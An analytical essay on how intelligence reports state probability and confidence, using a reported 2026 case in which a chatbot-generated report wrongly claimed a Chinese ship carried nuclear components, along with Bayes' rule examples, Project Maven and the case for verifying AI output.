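US agencies eventually adopted a scale much like Kent's. Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), gives seven probability ranges, with two equivalent terms for each.

| Terms | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% |
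| Likely, probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% |

The directive separates the likelihood of an event from the analyst's confidence in the basis for the judgment. Confidence depends on the logic and the evidence, including the quantity and quality of source material. Low confidence therefore means high uncertainty, whatever the likelihood. The directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, so that readers don't confuse the two.

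A report on the ship that followed this rule might have read, "The ship is likely carrying components for a nuclear weapons program. We have low confidence in this judgment because it rests on one reading of the cargo list." A commander could see from this why the ship deserved attention and why someone should check the list before anyone boarded.

An unclassified 2007 US estimate of Iran's nuclear program defined its confidence levels. Moderate confidence required credible and plausible information, but not the corroboration needed for high confidence. Low confidence usually meant the information was fragmented, poorly corroborated or of doubtful credibility. By these definitions, an unverified answer from a chatbot would probably deserve low confidence, even if the chatbot called the conclusion almost certain.

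The directive also requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, distinguish information from assumptions and judgments, and consider alternatives. It applies to analysis by the intelligence agencies. It is unclear from the public account whether the analyst's report fell under the directive or followed any of these rules.

### What numbers beside the words can do

Wintle and colleagues found that printing the official ranges beside the words helps readers interpret them. The words may add nothing to the numbers, however. In *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (2021), Mandel and Irwin compared words alone, numbers alone and both together in an experiment with 1,202 people. Numbers alone and the combination both led to better agreement with the official scale than words alone, but the combination was no better than numbers alone.

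Stating probabilities as numbers can also change decisions. In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) ran survey experiments with national security professionals. Those who received probabilities as numbers were less willing to support risky actions and more open to gathering further information than those who received them in words. The participants were only answering a survey, but if commanders planning a real boarding respond the same way, a number in the report on the ship might have led someone to check the manifest sooner.

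However, the same study found that using numbers made participants more overconfident when they had to estimate the probabilities themselves, especially if they were poor at estimating. An analyst who copies "90%" from a chatbot could mislead readers more than one who writes "we suspect".

Converting a good probability estimate into one of seven phrases also makes it less accurate. Suppose a well-calibrated forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.78. The report calls it "likely", and the reader takes the middle of the official range, 0.675. This worsens the expected Brier score by (0.78 − 0.675)², or about 0.011. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), Friedman and colleagues applied this kind of rounding to 888,328 geopolitical forecasts and found that it consistently reduced accuracy.

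All these experiments take the probability as given and test how well people understand or use it. They don't address the ship's main problem, which was that the claim was wrong. If the chatbot stated a high probability, printing "80–95%" beside "very likely" would have conveyed that unjustified confidence more precisely.

### How sure could the report have been?

A model's stated confidence isn't enough to answer this, because nuclear weapons components are a very rare cargo. Suppose that one ship in 10,000 carries such components, and that the chatbot flags 95% of those ships and 1% of all others. (These figures are invented.) A flag is then 95 times as probable from a ship with the components as from one without them. By Bayes' rule, the odds after a flag are

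$$\frac{1}{9999}\times 95 \approx \frac{1}{105}$$

or a probability of about 0.9%. On the directive's scale, this is slightly below "almost no chance", even though the chatbot is right about 95% of the ships with the components and 99% of the ships without them.

The analyst may have asked about this ship because it was already under suspicion. If earlier intelligence had put the probability at one in 100, the same answer from the chatbot would raise it to 49%, "a roughly even chance". A reader needs to know what led the analyst to the ship as well as the chatbot's answer. If that answer was already based on the earlier intelligence, the calculation would count the same evidence twice.

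An independent check could change the probability that the claim is true much more than using the chatbot again. Suppose the probability is 49% after the chatbot's answer, and an independent customs record then supports the claim. If such a record is 20 times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, the probability rises to 95%. Asking AI to format the report has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the probability stays at 49% even if the text looks more official.

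### Safeguards a language model can imitate

Schuler (2026) writes in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. A standard format used to be some evidence that an analyst had followed the usual steps, because it took work to produce, but AI can now produce it without them.

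Suppose that 95% of properly checked reports have the standard format, but only 10% of unchecked drafts do. Seeing the format makes the odds that someone checked the report 9.5 times as high, which raises a 50% chance to about 90%. If AI gives 95% of unchecked drafts the same format, the chance stays at 50%. Readers who learned to trust the format when few unchecked drafts had it will trust it too much.

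The profession's other safeguards have the same weakness to varying degrees. For each safeguard, the table lists separately what a language model can write and the work that makes the safeguard useful.

| Safeguard | What a model can write | The work behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard likelihood term | "Very likely" | Estimating the probability from the evidence and from how rare the cargo is |
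| Confidence level | "Moderate confidence" | Judging the quality and independence of the sources |
| Description of sources | "Multiple sources indicate" | Opening the sources and comparing them with the claim |
| Separation of information and judgment | Two labeled paragraphs | Checking that the "information" is really in the manifest |
| Alternative explanations | A list of civilian uses | Looking for evidence that would rule some of them out |
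| Review by a colleague | A critique of the draft | Giving the original material to someone who hasn't seen the conclusion |

A likelihood term would have protected least against this error, because the analyst could have chosen the correct word for a wrong probability and the report would still have complied with the scale. A confidence level would have helped only if someone had asked what it was based on.

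Comparing the claim with the manifest and the signals intelligence was the safeguard most likely to catch the mistake, and it is roughly what officials did before they stopped the operation. The analyst could have done it before circulating the report, although CNN didn't report how long the comparison took or whether it needed a specialist.

A model can help with some of this work. It could quote the line of the manifest that supports each claim, and ordinary code could check that the quotation appears in the document. It could also list civilian uses for the cargo, giving the analyst a reason to doubt the first answer. But a model can quote a line correctly and still misinterpret it. A second run of the same model could repeat the misreading, so its agreement would be only partly independent evidence.

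### Maven's language layer

The ship incident involved a chatbot, and no one has described a detector score in it. Maven, the best-known US military AI system, is closer to the drone example because a language model can work with detections from other software. Nothing public links Maven to the report on the ship.

The Defense Department began Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video. The software company Palantir now supplies the Maven Smart System, which puts computer-vision detections on a map with other military data. In November 2024 Anthropic and Palantir announced that US intelligence and defense agencies would be able to use Anthropic's Claude models in Palantir's software.

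A Palantir demonstration from 2023 shows roughly how such an interface works. The program alerted an operator to enemy equipment near friendly forces. The operator asked a chatbot what units were in the area, and it suggested a likely formation. The operator then requested better pictures, and a drone identified a tank. The chatbot generated three ways to attack it, and the operator sent them to a commander. The demonstration was a sales presentation, so it doesn't show how soldiers use Maven.

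Each of these steps can change how certain the result appears. The detector may give the tank a confidence score. The language model then infers a whole unit from the equipment, and the commander receives a list of attacks, perhaps without the score.

The scores matter because detectors perform differently in different conditions. Bloomberg's *AI Warfare Is Already Here* (2024) reported that soldiers in one Army corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and about 30% in snow. These figures are more than two years old and don't measure how many of Maven's tank labels were false alarms. Still, the sentence "There is a tank near the bridge" would read the same in sunshine and in snow. Public accounts don't explain whether Maven's language layer includes the detection scores in its answers, or whether users see them elsewhere on the screen.

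Maven was in use when a US strike hit a school in Minab, Iran, and killed about 120 children. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) describes press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (*Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, Outlook India, September 2026).

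Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (June 2026). Minab is therefore not evidence about language interfaces. If the target information was out of date, a map or a table could have been just as misleading as a sentence.

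### A failure of verification or of the interface

The same argument applies to the ship. On this view, the chatbot made an ordinary mistake, and the real failure was that nobody checked it before the report went out. Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told the Global Times that analysts should keep the traditional practice of checking information against several sources. Shen Yi of Fudan University warned the same newspaper about the risks of putting speed before verification. The Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in criticizing the US military, but the point doesn't depend on who makes it. The Maritime Executive notes that companies that adopt AI likewise hold the person who delivers the work responsible for it.

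A 1993 case supports this view. US officials insisted that another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, was taking chemical weapons ingredients to Iran, but inspectors searched its cargo in Saudi Arabia and found none. False intelligence about a ship's cargo therefore doesn't require a chatbot. In the 2026 case, officials found the error once they examined the underlying intelligence, which suggests that an earlier check could have found it.

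But whether people check depends partly on what they see. CNN's sources described officials discovering that AI had generated the report, which suggests that at least some readers hadn't known. A label might have led them to examine the evidence before aircraft took off, though no experiment has compared labeled and unlabeled intelligence reports in such a situation. Time pressure alone may not explain the delay, because the military had long enough to prepare a boarding party, while participants in the aircraft-identification experiment had only seconds to decide.

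People may also check less as they get used to chatbots. Defense One (2026) describes research at the Wharton business school in which users spent less and less time checking a language model's results. They sometimes relied on the model even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers called "cognitive surrender". Telling users to verify everything is therefore unlikely to be enough. Nicholas Clark, a former intelligence officer with Special Operations Command units, warned of the same general danger in *The Dangers of Overreliance* (2025), less than a year before the incident.

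The number of users makes checking harder. The Defense Department's generative AI service, GenAI.mil, had more than two million users in one week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). If one user in 100,000 circulated a serious error each week, there would be 20 such errors a week. Most users probably do routine office work, and nobody has said that the analyst used this service. Even so, experts can't check every answer if each check takes an hour.

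Giving up AI would also have drawbacks. Fortune (2024) describes an earlier project on fentanyl trafficking from China in which analysis with AI far outperformed analysis by people alone. The Pentagon wants to adopt AI faster, and its January 2026 strategy calls for an "AI-first" force. Its principles for responsible AI already require systems to be traceable. But Schuler, citing CNN, reports that military organizations use different systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying AI output.

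The verification view is right that checking the answer would most directly have stopped this error. But the interface also did harm, because the second use of AI made an unchecked answer look like a finished report. The standard template could require the analyst to attach the original line of the manifest to each claim about cargo, name the person who compared the two, and mark any claim that nobody has checked. Software should leave the name blank until that person signs, so a commander can see whom to call before sending aircraft.
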